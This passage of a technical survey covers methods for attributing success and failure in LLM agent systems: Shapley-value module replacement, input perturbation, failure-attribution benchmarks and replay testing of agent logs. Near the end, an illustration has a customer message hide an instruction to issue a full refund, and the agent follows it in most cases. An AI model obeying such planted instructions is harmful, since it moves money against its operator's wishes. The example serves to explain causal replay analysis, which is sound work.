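| Theorem proving | 5.5% → 85.3% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
| Robot cooperation | 8.9% → 92.6% | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 |
| Operating system | 1.0% → 60.8% | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |

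The action component mattered most in theorem proving, where every line has to follow strict rules, and the reasoning component mattered most in the operating-system tasks, where the agent learns much of what it needs as it works.

The shopping test has 110 tasks, so its small Shapley values may be noise. If each task is scored as a success or failure and the runs vary independently, the standard error of a Shapley value on this test is about 2.5 points, and only the value for action is large enough to suggest a real effect.

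The models are from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform, but the comparisons still show how components interact. Replacing all four modules raised the score in 55 of the 63 pairings of a test model with a task, but some of the losses were large. In ticket ordering, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a success rate of 1.6%, compared with 19.9% for the default model with 8 billion. The larger model's Shapley value was −27.5 points for the action module and +8.9 for the reasoning module.

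Replacing one module alone can also be misleading about how much it contributes when other modules are replaced too. On the algebra problems, putting Claude into the planning module alone lowered the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%, although the paper describes this as an improvement. Adding Claude's action module raised the rate to 63.2%, and adding its reasoning module raised it to 78.0%.

Yang, Huang and colleagues argue that developers can build better agents by combining the modules with the highest Shapley values. The results only partly support this. These combinations beat the best single model on four of the seven tasks and matched it on two. In mathematics, the combination solved 83.8% of the problems, while Qwen2.5-32B running all four modules solved 86.6%. A Shapley value averages over mixtures of one test model with the default model, so it doesn't measure how modules from two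 different test models work together.

### How the default model shapes the answer

A high Shapley value in CapaBench means the test model did a job much better than the default model. It does not measure how much the system needs that job done. Suppose a task succeeds only if both the plan and the action are good, and the test model does both well. For this same task and test model, all the credit goes to action if the default model plans well but acts badly, and to planning if the default model acts well but plans badly.

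Claude's 1.2 points for planning in theorem proving could therefore mean that planning hardly matters there, or that the default model already plans well enough. An analyst could tell which by replacing the planner with something much worse, such as a fixed one-line plan, and checking whether the success rate falls sharply.

Yang, Huang and colleagues repeated the robot test with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default and checked what share of test-model pairs kept the same order. It was 92% for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection; a random order would give 50%. The ranking of models on reasoning and action barely depended on the default, but the ranking on reflection was close to arbitrary. The sizes of the values also changed, so a statement like "reasoning contributed 39 points" holds only for the default model used to measure it.

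The choice of test model matters just as much. In online shopping, GLM-4-air gained 10.6 points from planning and lost 5.9 from action, while Qwen2.5-32B lost 3.0 from planning and gained 15.6 from action. Which module matters for shopping therefore depends on both the test model and the model it replaces.

### Disturbing the input instead

Replacing a component requires another version of it, and measuring success usually requires correct answers. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) avoid both requirements by disturbing the input and checking which components react. They tested a railway inspection system in which an object detector passes signs and signals to five specialised classifiers.

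1. Run the system on a picture and store every component's output.
2. Add fog, snow, blur or noise to the picture and run the system again.
3. Check each component against a rule about what should stay the same. A classifier must give the same label, for instance, and the detector must not report new objects.
4. Count a system failure whenever any component breaks its rule.
5. Give each component a failure score FCᵢ, the share of system failures in which it broke its rule. The algorithm adds to the score if the component ran in only one of the two versions.

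The scores then become shares:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}$$

For foggy pictures, the detector had a share of 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. The shares should add up to 1 under the formula, but these add up to 0.85. The other classifiers never ran, so they can't account for the missing 0.15, and the shares are safer to read as a ranking.

Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the shares show correlation, not cause. Suppose the detector breaks its rule in all of 100 failures, and in 60 of them a classifier also changes its label because the detector gave it a badly cropped picture. The detector gets 62.5% of the blame and the classifier 37.5%, although repairing the detector would prevent every failure. A replacement test, in which the classifier receives the original crop, would reveal this by showing whether its label still changes.

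The method also measures consistency rather than correctness, so a classifier that always reads "80" as "60" never breaks its rule. To check the method, Chowdhury and D'Souza used it to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers, and the estimates were within two percentage points of the true values. From these estimates, they identified a custom network as the worst, at 81.3%. Its true accuracy was 80.0%, slightly higher than another network's 79.8%. SETA can therefore point to components worth testing, but it cannot reliably rank components with similar accuracy.

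### Credit for agents in a team

Developers who train several agents together need to know which of them deserve credit for a success. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Shapley values to assign this credit. When the calculation leaves out an agent, that agent either does nothing or is replaced by a fixed reference model, and the other agents continue from the point where it would first have acted. The paper reports no experiments.

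The paper states that the agents' shares add up to the team's score. As with any Shapley values, this is true only if a team made up entirely of replacements (the empty set) scores 0. If the replacements score 0.30 and the real team scores 0.85, the Shapley values add up to 0.55, the improvement over the replacements. An agent with a value of 0.11 accounts for 20% of that improvement, but the paper's formula would give it 13% because it divides by the full score.

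*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies a similar idea in SHARP, a method for training a planner and the subagents it calls. A subagent's credit is the result of the run minus the result with that subagent's work masked. This is a leave-one-out calculation, although it is named "Shapley-based" credit. It takes one extra test per subagent instead of one per combination of subagents.

After training, 13.0% of the subagents had positive credit, up from 11.0%, and 4.4% had negative credit, down from 5.5%. The other 83% or so made no difference when the researchers masked them one at a time. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of these subagents' work could be redundant or neutral. But in a leave-one-out test, two subagents that find the same fact both get zero credit, even if the answer depends on that fact, because each can supply it when the other is masked. A developer who removed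 every subagent with zero credit could break the system.

The credit did help training. SHARP averaged 32.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best competing method. This result is stronger evidence that the credit is useful for training than that it correctly explains any one run.

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) try to get Shapley values from a single run. A language model reads the record of that run, starts from the parts of the answer that earned points, and traces which agents' statements each part relied on. Suppose agent B supplies the key evidence, agent C rewords it, and agent E writes the answer from B's original. B and E are enough to support the answer, so each gets half the credit and C gets none.

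The SLIC method was compared with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions answered by three agents. Rank agreement is 1 when two methods order the agents identically and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Method | Rank agreement with exact values | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1.00 | 95.9 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.58 | 54.8 |
| SLIC | 0.81 | 13.7 |
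| One overall judgment by a language model | 0.48 | 13.7 |

This was a favourable test, because the three agents worked on separate subproblems and never influenced one another. Exact values were not available for four other, more complicated systems, so Jiang, Zhu and Zhu corrupted each agent's output and measured how far the score fell. Corrupting agents with more credit generally caused larger falls, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 for medium and strong corruption. They also found agents that contributed little content but could make the whole system fail when corrupted, so an agent with a low share of the credit is not necessarily safe to neglect.

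SLIC has a language model read the record and judge what each agent relied on, so its result can be wrong wherever the model misjudges this. It does not run a counterfactual test of its own.

### More calls to the same model

Instead of replacing a component, a developer can call it more often and take a majority vote. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that accuracy can first rise and then fall as the number of calls grows. For a question with two possible answers and an odd number of calls K, the chance that the majority is right is

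$$P_K(p)=\sum_{j>K/2}\binom{K}{j}p^j(1-p)^{K-j}$$

where p is the chance that one call is right. As in Condorcet's jury theorem, more calls push this towards 1 if p is above one half. If p is below one half, they push it towards 0.

Suppose 60% of the questions are easy, with p = 0.8, and 40% are hard, with p = 0.4.

| Calls per question | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
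| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% | 69.6% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 15.4% | 66.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Seven calls work best here, and a vote over a very large number of calls does worse than a single call. Accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly until it can't improve further, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling.

Chen, Davis and colleagues observed this pattern with GPT-3.5 on 500 fact-checking questions, using between 2 and 1,000 calls. On one hard question, a call gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large vote was almost certain to be wrong. Newer models would answer many of these questions easily, which changes the best number of calls but not the arithmetic. A stable answer from many calls therefore shows which answer the model tends to give, but is not evidence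 that the answer is right.

### What each method costs

The number of runs depends on whether the analyst tests combinations. A system with n components requires the following number of runs in each case, assuming one run per version.

| Method | Runs per case | With four components |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one component at a time | n + 1 | 5 |
| Replace every combination, for Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 16 |
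| Disturb the input in d ways | d + 1 | 76, if d is 75 |
| Trace a single run with a language model | 1 | 1, plus the tracing |

CapaBench tests nine models that share the all-default version of the agent, so it needs 136 versions in total. Running each version on about 1,500 tasks takes roughly 200,000 runs. An analyst with a smaller budget can replace components one at a time and then test only the pairs that seem likely to interact, such as a detector and the language model that receives its output.

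### From an average to one decision

All these averages can hide opposite effects. Repairing the detector raised the number of satisfactory captions by 102 in 1,000. That could mean 102 captions became satisfactory and none got worse, or 202 became satisfactory and 100 got worse. The teddy bear example shows that some captions got worse. Telling a user who asks about that picture that the detector is usually worth repairing would mislead them.

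To explain one decision, the analyst has to replace the component in that case, and repeat the test if the outputs vary from run to run. Even a clear result shows only that the replacement would have been enough to change the decision. In the blender case, a detector that left out the blender might have prevented the bad caption, and so might a reranker that rejected that caption. If both replacements work, the developer has two possible repairs and still has to decide which component should have caught the mistake.

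## Finding the decisive step in the log of an agent run

When an agent run fails, the developer often has only its log as evidence. The log can contain more than a hundred steps, and the mistake that caused the failure may come long before anything looks wrong. Researchers call the search for that mistake failure attribution. Many of their methods have a language model read the log, or a graph of dependencies built from it, without running the agents again.

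### What makes an error decisive

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, and the definition that most later work uses. Let τ be a failed run, and let Z be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Let τ̃⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would result if someone corrected the error at step i, left the earlier steps as they were, and let the agents continue from there. The error is decisive if this corrected run succeeds, and the step to report is the earliest such step:

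$$i^*=\min\{\,i : Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(i)})=0\,\}$$

One agent acts at each step, so the decisive step also identifies the responsible agent.

The definition takes the earliest step because several steps usually qualify. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a run from Who&When in which agents had to count the films that two rankings share. At step 16, one agent left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one ranking, and used the film below it instead. At step 19, the system answered five, although the correct count was six. Correcting step 16 would have led to the right answer, but so would changing "five" to "six" at step 19. The last step qualifies in any run that ends with a wrong answer, because replacing that answer with the right one always corrects the result. Taking the earliest error leads the developer to the faulty comparison at step 16.

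The chosen step must also contain an error. Without that condition, the rule would often pick the first step, since a planner could have prevented almost any later mistake by giving more detailed instructions. Some disagreements between annotators arise because they must judge whether a vague instruction counts as an error.

### Three ways to read a log

The original Who&When tests compared three ways for a language model to search a log.

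- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning, judges after each step whether the decisive error has occurred, and stops at the first yes.
- By halving: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

For a log of 130 steps, the first method takes one call to the model, the second up to 130, and the third eight. In step-by-step reading, the model cannot see whether the agents later corrected a mistake. Halving cannot recover from choosing the wrong half. If each of the eight choices were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the search would reach the correct step only 43% of the time.

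None of the three is best everywhere. Deng and colleagues tested them on Who&When with the model GLM-5.2:

| Reading method | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| By halving | 31.5% | 60.9% |

Reading the whole log at once was worst at finding the exact step but best at finding the right part of the log. On TraceElephant, a benchmark that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, it was best at finding the exact step, scoring 28.1%, compared with 16.7% for reading step by step and 12.9% for halving. A developer should therefore compare the methods on a few of the system's own failures before choosing one.

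### Following an error through the log

Other methods first work out which steps used information from which earlier ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) presents one such method, EMFA. Its five stages would apply to the film example as follows.

1. Find where the failure becomes visible. A model derives the requirements for success from the task alone, then searches the last five steps for the latest one that answers the question. Here that is step 19, with the answer "five".
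2. Build the graph. The model divides the log into subtasks and links two steps if the later one uses information from the earlier one. This gives the chain 12 → 16 → 19.
3. Trace the error. EMFA works back from step 19 to collect the steps it relied on. It then goes through them in order and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. The table at step 12 is right, step 16 omits a film, and step 19 repeats the resulting count.
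4. List the candidates. EMFA takes at most two steps from such chains and at most two from loops, in which agents keep repeating an action without making progress. Step 16 is the obvious candidate here.
5. Compare the repairs. For each candidate, the model judges whether a minimal correction would have prevented the failure. Including *Demon Slayer* at step 16 gives six, so EMFA would report step 16, the step that the benchmark's annotators also chose.

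The search for loops covers failures in which no false information passes between steps, such as an agent that keeps reloading a page that never opens. Without the loop candidates, EMFA's step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% on runs by automatically assembled teams of agents. When the model chose candidates directly from the log, accuracy was 29.4%, which is good evidence that tracing the error helps. But three newer models reached only about 40% with the same method, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4o, so the prompts may suit GPT-4o particularly well. The fifth stage is also only a prediction, because nobody runs the corrected version.

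A link between two steps shows where information came from, but not whether the second step used it correctly. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the answer. BLADE therefore checks selected handoffs between steps and labels each one, for example as faithful use, misinterpretation, or an existing error passed on. Adding these checks to the links raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on four sets of runs.

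A faulty handoff is still weak evidence of what made a run fail. A decision that BLADE flagged as introducing an error was the decisive step in 59.5% of cases in runs with a deliberately inserted error, but in 11.9% of cases in the naturally occurring failures of Who&When. Runs without inserted errors often contain several mistakes, many of which don't affect the outcome.

### Accuracy on natural failures

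Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, produced 58 of the runs, and teams that the program CaptainAgent assembled for each task produced the other 126. Experts labelled the responsible agent and decisive step over several rounds until they agreed. In the original tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, all three reading methods did worse than random guessing at finding the step in runs from the automatically assembled teams.

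Accuracy has risen a lot since then. The table gives step accuracy for methods that did not have the correct answer to the task. The first and last rows come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which presents another graph-based method.

| Method | Model | Hand-designed team (58 runs) | Assembled teams (126 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | Opus 5 | 22.4% | 46.4% |
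| EMFA | GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | Jev | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| Influence graphs | Opus 5 | 29.3% | 55.2% |

Much of the improvement comes from better models, since Opus 5 does fairly well just by reading the whole log. On the hand-designed team, the three graph-based methods found the right step in 19, 18 and 17 of the 58 runs, which is too close to rank them reliably. DeFA, which also traces errors through a graph, found the right step in 97 of all 184 runs (52.7%), while the other three found it in about 82 to 86.

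Comparisons between papers are risky even when the papers use the same logs. When given the whole log at once, Opus 5 and Jev each found the exact step in about 40% of the 184 runs, while the three models that Deng and colleagues tested found it in 15% to 18%. GLM-5.2's accuracy rose from 17.9% to 46.7% when Deng and colleagues also accepted the steps immediately before and after the labelled one. The models may have counted steps differently from the annotators, although Deng and colleagues converted the numbering before scoring.

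A developer who gets a step number from any of these methods should therefore also read the steps around it. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions a method that returns a calibrated range of steps instead of a single one, which better reflects the uncertainty when the exact step is unclear.

### Inserted errors and the clues they leave

Experts need a lot of time to label failures, so newer benchmarks create failures themselves. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) exactly replayed successful runs up to a chosen step, inserted an error there and let the agents continue. They kept a run only if the error made it fail (*ReCast*, 2026). The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs involving text, images or video. The dataset's page, *whowhen pro*, lists 17 types of error, from numerical mistakes to poor delegation.

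This gives the labels a firmer basis than an expert's opinion, because the original step led to success at least once. But the labels are not certain. Agents behave differently from run to run, so some of these runs might have failed after the chosen step even without the inserted error.

Accuracy is much higher here than on Who&When. On 300 text runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the exact step in 80.3%, compared with 69.7% for reading the whole log at once. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the runs with a single agent because methods can already solve nearly all of them. Runs by teams of agents remain harder. BLADE found the step in 80.9% of Magentic-One runs, but in only 65.4% and 56.6% of runs by two other teams. Naming the type of error is harder still. DeFA got it right in 41.0% of the 300 runs, so it often finds the step where the error occurred without correctly identifying the type of error.

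High scores on inserted errors can also come from clues that the insertion left behind. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without access to the task or any other step. Given only the agents' reasoning, it found the inserted error in all 311 runs of one agent system, while GPT-4.1, given the whole logs, found it in 58.8% of those runs. The classifier also found the error in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of a second system, which supplies more than half of the benchmark's text runs.

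In all but one of the 311 runs, the steps after the inserted error have no recorded reasoning, which gives a second clue to where the error is. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both found the error almost every time. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by only 4 and 9 points. The clue therefore explains the trained models' success, but little of the accuracy of ordinary prompted models.

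Guo and colleagues found a similar leak in the Magentic-One runs. The planner keeps a record of every instruction it gives, and in 636 of 811 runs, the only instruction that differed from that record was the inserted error. They removed the record before testing any method. A score on this benchmark is hard to interpret unless the researchers reporting it also removed the record.

The mix of natural and inserted errors can even decide which method looks better. On a benchmark that contains both, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors:

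| | Inserted errors (108) | Natural errors (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The inserted errors also occurred more often in coding tasks, which may explain part of the difference. A developer whose system fails without inserted errors should still give more weight to results on natural failures. *LongRCA Bench* provides 1,140 natural failures from long runs.

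Another precaution is to train without labelled steps, so that a model cannot learn clues from the labels. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains on 103 successful runs and looks for steps that depart from them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) argues that successful runs contain no information about decisive errors. Its method learns from failed runs without step labels, and the paper reports better results.

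### What the log has to record

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Suppose an agent calculates a profit from the wrong revenue figure. An analyst who sees only the agent's output cannot tell whether the agent misread a correct figure or received a wrong one. A different agent is at fault in each case, and a different repair is needed.

Chen and colleagues examined the 184 cases and concluded that, in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably identify the decisive step from the outputs alone. They built TraceElephant to fill this gap. It contains 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems: CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that writes software. For each run, TraceElephant records:

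- the task, each agent's instructions and tools, and the system's design and code;
- the order of the steps and the agent that acted at each one;
- everything that agent received, including earlier messages;
- everything it produced, and the tools it called, with their inputs, results and status.

The researchers then removed parts of the record to measure how much each part mattered. The reader in this test was a language-model agent that could search the log and see the correct answer to the task.

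| Available record | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The inputs matter most for finding the decisive step. With only the outputs, the reader could still name the right agent about half the time, probably because an agent's role suggests which mistakes it could make. A developer who has to choose what to store should therefore keep the full input of every step, even though it takes far more space than the outputs. Storing it during the run is also much safer than reconstructing it afterwards, because a repeated run may go differently.

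Even with complete records, the reader missed the decisive step in 70% of cases. The labels account for some of these misses. Before the experts discussed the uncertain cases, their agreement was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the agent, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### When a verifier misses the mistake

Many systems include an agent that checks the others' work, and researchers disagree about which agent is responsible when the checker misses an error. Suppose a research agent invents a company's founding date at step 4, a verifier approves it at step 6, and a writer puts it in the final answer at step 9. The earliest-error rule selects the research agent, because correcting step 4 would have saved the run. TraceElephant's rule selects the step at which failure becomes inevitable. Here that is the verifier's approval at step 6, because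 the run could still have recovered until the agent responsible for catching such mistakes missed this one.

TraceElephant's rule suits a developer who expects language models to invent facts occasionally and added a verifier for that reason. A repaired verifier could catch mistakes by every agent it checks, while repairing the research agent prevents only that agent's mistakes. But the rule makes responsibility depend on job descriptions. If the verifier's instructions had mentioned only spelling, the decisive error in the same log would be at step 4. If three verifiers in a row approve the false date, then under a literal reading of the rule only the last one is responsible, although each had the same chance to catch the mistake.

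The earliest-error rule does not depend on who had the job of checking, but it hides the failure of a safeguard. An explanation should therefore say both that the false date first appeared at step 4 and that the verifier missed it at step 6. A developer can then decide which step to repair, and a manager who has to assign responsibility can see how the answer depends on the rule.

The choice of rule also affects benchmark scores. In Who&When Pro, the label marks the step where the researchers inserted the error, even if a verifier later missed it. A method that follows TraceElephant's rule could give a sensible answer and still be marked wrong. *CoEvo-RSI* describes the decisive step as the one where failure becomes unrecoverable, yet it uses Who&When Pro as one of its tests.

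A similar question arises between an agent that plans and one that carries out the plan. For runs that get stuck in a loop, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding the planner responsible if it keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated error messages, and the other agent responsible if it fails each time the planner tries a new approach. The paper also assigns no responsibility for a mistake that the agents later corrected. This fits the definition of a decisive error, since the run would have failed without that mistake too. TraceElephant goes further and also moves responsibility away from a mistake that another agent should have corrected but did not.

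### Failures with more than one cause

All these rules assume that one step explains the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tested this assumption by having three experts independently examine 289 failed runs. The experts marked every step they considered a cause of the failure and described what the agent should have done instead. Each expert spent about 31 minutes on a run by a hand-designed team and 14 minutes on one by an automatically assembled team, and the work took 346 hours in total.

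| Experts who marked the step | Share of marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

The experts sometimes disagreed because they had different ideas about how to do the task. For example, an expert who expects an agent to search the web first might mark starting with code as a mistake, while another would consider it reasonable.

These figures show that experts often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. They are weaker evidence that no decisive error exists, because the experts were not looking for the earliest step where a correction would have prevented the failure. Three people could agree on that step and still mark different later ones. The agreement of 0.64 in TraceElephant is more relevant here and suggests that experts often, but far from always, find the same step.

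In and colleagues also argue that language models seemed bad at failure attribution mainly because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. In their own test, models ranked the steps and were scored on how well the ranking matched the number of experts who had marked each step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-designed teams, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. This shows that the models find many of the steps that experts consider important, but the single labels may not have been the main obstacle, since step accuracy on Who&When has risen from 14% to about 50% with the labels unchanged.

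A more basic problem is that some failures have no decisive error. Suppose a report must give a company's revenue and founding date, and one agent gets the revenue wrong while another independently gets the date wrong. The report still fails if only one mistake is corrected, so neither mistake meets the definition. A method that always returns one step will still name one of them, and a developer who fixes only that mistake will see the same task fail again.

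In that case, the analyst should look for the smallest set of steps that would make the run succeed if they were all corrected. Here the set contains both mistakes. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, on the measure used earlier for votes, because correcting it makes a difference only if the other is corrected too. The analyst should treat the final answer separately, because rewriting it would correct both mistakes at once without repairing either agent.

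To find such cases in a log, an analyst can ask several models to list every step that contributed to the failure. Rankings were better when In and colleagues combined models from different families than when they asked one model three times. On the hand-designed teams, the best combination of three models scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the best single model. For each step on the resulting list, the analyst should record the error, the correct action and the other errors that would also need correcting. If two steps are independent mistakes, the explanation has to present both as causes, even if every model ranked one of them first.

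## Re-running an agent run to test an explanation

A log can fit several convincing explanations of the same failure. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that wrongly answered "North" when asked to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula in early 2024. One language model read the log and attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. A model trained to trace failures attributed it to step 2, where an agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. Both explanations are hypotheses until someone tests them, although the second sounds better. If the wrong file caused the failure, the agents should succeed more often when re-run with the right file at step 2, and correcting only the code at step 6 should make little difference.

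An analyst can test such a hypothesis as follows.

1. Restore the messages, files and databases to their state just before the suspected step.
2. Replace the action at that step with a corrected one and change nothing else.
3. Let the same agents continue to the end on their own.
4. Repeat this many times from the same restored state, because agents behave differently from run to run.
5. Make the same number of runs from that state with the original action in place.
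6. Compare the two failure rates.

The unchanged runs in the fifth step show how often the agents recover without any repair.

### How much 20 re-runs can show

Suppose an agent books the wrong flight, and an analyst suspects step 8, where it misread a date. With the original action in place, 16 of 20 re-runs fail (80%). With the correct date, 6 of 20 fail (30%). The correction lowers the failure rate by 50 percentage points, and the standard error of this difference is

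$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{20}+\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{20}}\approx 0.136$$

The 95% interval is 0.50 ± 1.96 × 0.136, or 23 to 77 points. Combining Wilson intervals for the two rates, which suits small samples better, gives 19 to 70 points. The correction almost certainly helps, but the size of its effect is uncertain. With 80 runs of each kind, the first interval's margin would shrink from 27 points to 13, but with five of each it would be 53, more than the estimated effect of 50 points.

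The 70% success rate after the correction overstates its effect, because 20% of the unchanged runs also succeed. The test also can't prove that the correction would have prevented the recorded failure. If we pair 100 unchanged runs, 80 of which fail, with 100 corrected runs, 70 of which succeed, the correction turns a failure into a success in somewhere between 50 and 70 pairs. So even if both rates are exact, they show only that the correction would prevent between 63% and 88% of the failures.

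### Testing hypotheses with DoVer

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of test. The program splits a failed run into attempts wherever the agents made a new plan, and a language model proposes one faulty step for each attempt. The program then edits the plan or an instruction at that step, resumes the run from a saved checkpoint, and repeats this three times.

A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents follow the edit in at least two runs but make little progress. Many cases are inconclusive, mostly because the agents did not carry out the edit.

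| Failed tasks | Edited runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

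One refuted hypothesis was that a browsing agent could not find a data file about train passengers. The agent had already opened the file. With the edit, the agent opened the file again as instructed, but the run still failed.

In one inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction to the agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that. Such a result is not evidence against the hypothesis. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three previously inconclusive cases.

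### Recoveries without a repair

Ma and colleagues report no re-runs without edits, so their results don't show how many of these successes came from the edits. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, did re-runs both with and without edits. In 50 failed runs for each system, they repaired local errors that had not obviously decided the outcome.

| System and tasks | Unchanged runs that succeeded | Repaired runs that succeeded | Difference (95% interval) |
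|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |

DoVer's 49.0% comes from MathChat on GSMPlus, where 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when re-run without any repair. Much of DoVer's best result may therefore be luck, although the comparison is indirect because the two experiments used different runs and different kinds of repair. Luck is a weaker explanation for DoVer's results on GAIA, where it also used Magentic-One, because that system's failed runs rarely succeeded when re-run unchanged.

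Requiring two successes out of three re-runs is a weak test of an edit when failed runs often recover without one. If unchanged re-runs succeed 42% of the time, an edit with no effect would pass 38% of the time.

AgenTracer has a similar weakness. To label a failed run, it corrects one step at a time, starting with the first, and continues the run from there until a run succeeds. Its published algorithm tries each correction once. If 20% of runs recover by luck and none of the first five steps matters, there is still a 67% chance that one of them will appear decisive. This biases the labels towards the start of the run. *VERSE* (2026), which repairs runs of coding agents, counts a repair only if a second replay also solves the task. In this example, that would lower the chance from 67% to 18%.

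AgenTracer also inserted errors into successful runs, which brought the total to more than 2,000 labelled failures. A small model trained on these failures found the exact step in 20.7% of the hand-designed team's runs in Who&When and 37.3% of the assembled teams' runs, without seeing the correct answers. It did better than much larger models on the hand-designed team's runs, but methods from 2026 do better than it on both groups.

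In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) subtract the success rate of unchanged runs from every result. They had 13 models diagnose 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop. For each failure, the model chose one step and a replacement action for it, and the researchers did five runs with the new action and five with the original. The best model, Grok 4.7, reached a success rate of 55.8%, 51.3 percentage points more than the unchanged runs. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

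In one of these failures, an agent owed a customer compensation for late deliveries and sent an inadequate email. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43. All five runs with the rewritten email succeeded, compared with one of five with the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. None of the five runs with that change succeeded, compared with three of five runs from the same step without it. The correction seems to have made failure more likely, although five runs are too few to be sure.

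Guessing from a step's position also works less well under replay. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always naming the last step matched 88% and 96% of the labels on two sets of customer-service runs. But when Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step, the effect of its correction fell from 45.2 points to 28.1.

### Redrawing a step with Causal Agent Replay

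A correction shows whether a particular repair works. In June 2026, Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, proposed a test that needs no correct action. The analyst has the same model choose again at a step and measures how often the outcome changes. Shah describes a run as

$$\tau=[s_0,(a_1,o_1),\dots,(a_n,o_n),y],\qquad a_k\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_k)$$

Here sₖ is the agent's full input before it acts at step k. The agent draws its action aₖ at random from its policy π, which gives the probability of each action. The tool then returns oₖ, and y is the score of the whole run. This is a causal model because each part depends only on what came before, so an analyst can change one part and re-run everything after it.

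The program can redraw an action from the same policy, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. The main test uses redrawing.

Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order (step 1), decides to refund it (step 2), issues the refund (step 3) and writes a confirmation (step 4). Suppose also that the agent decides to refund in 60% of cases and always carries out its decision.

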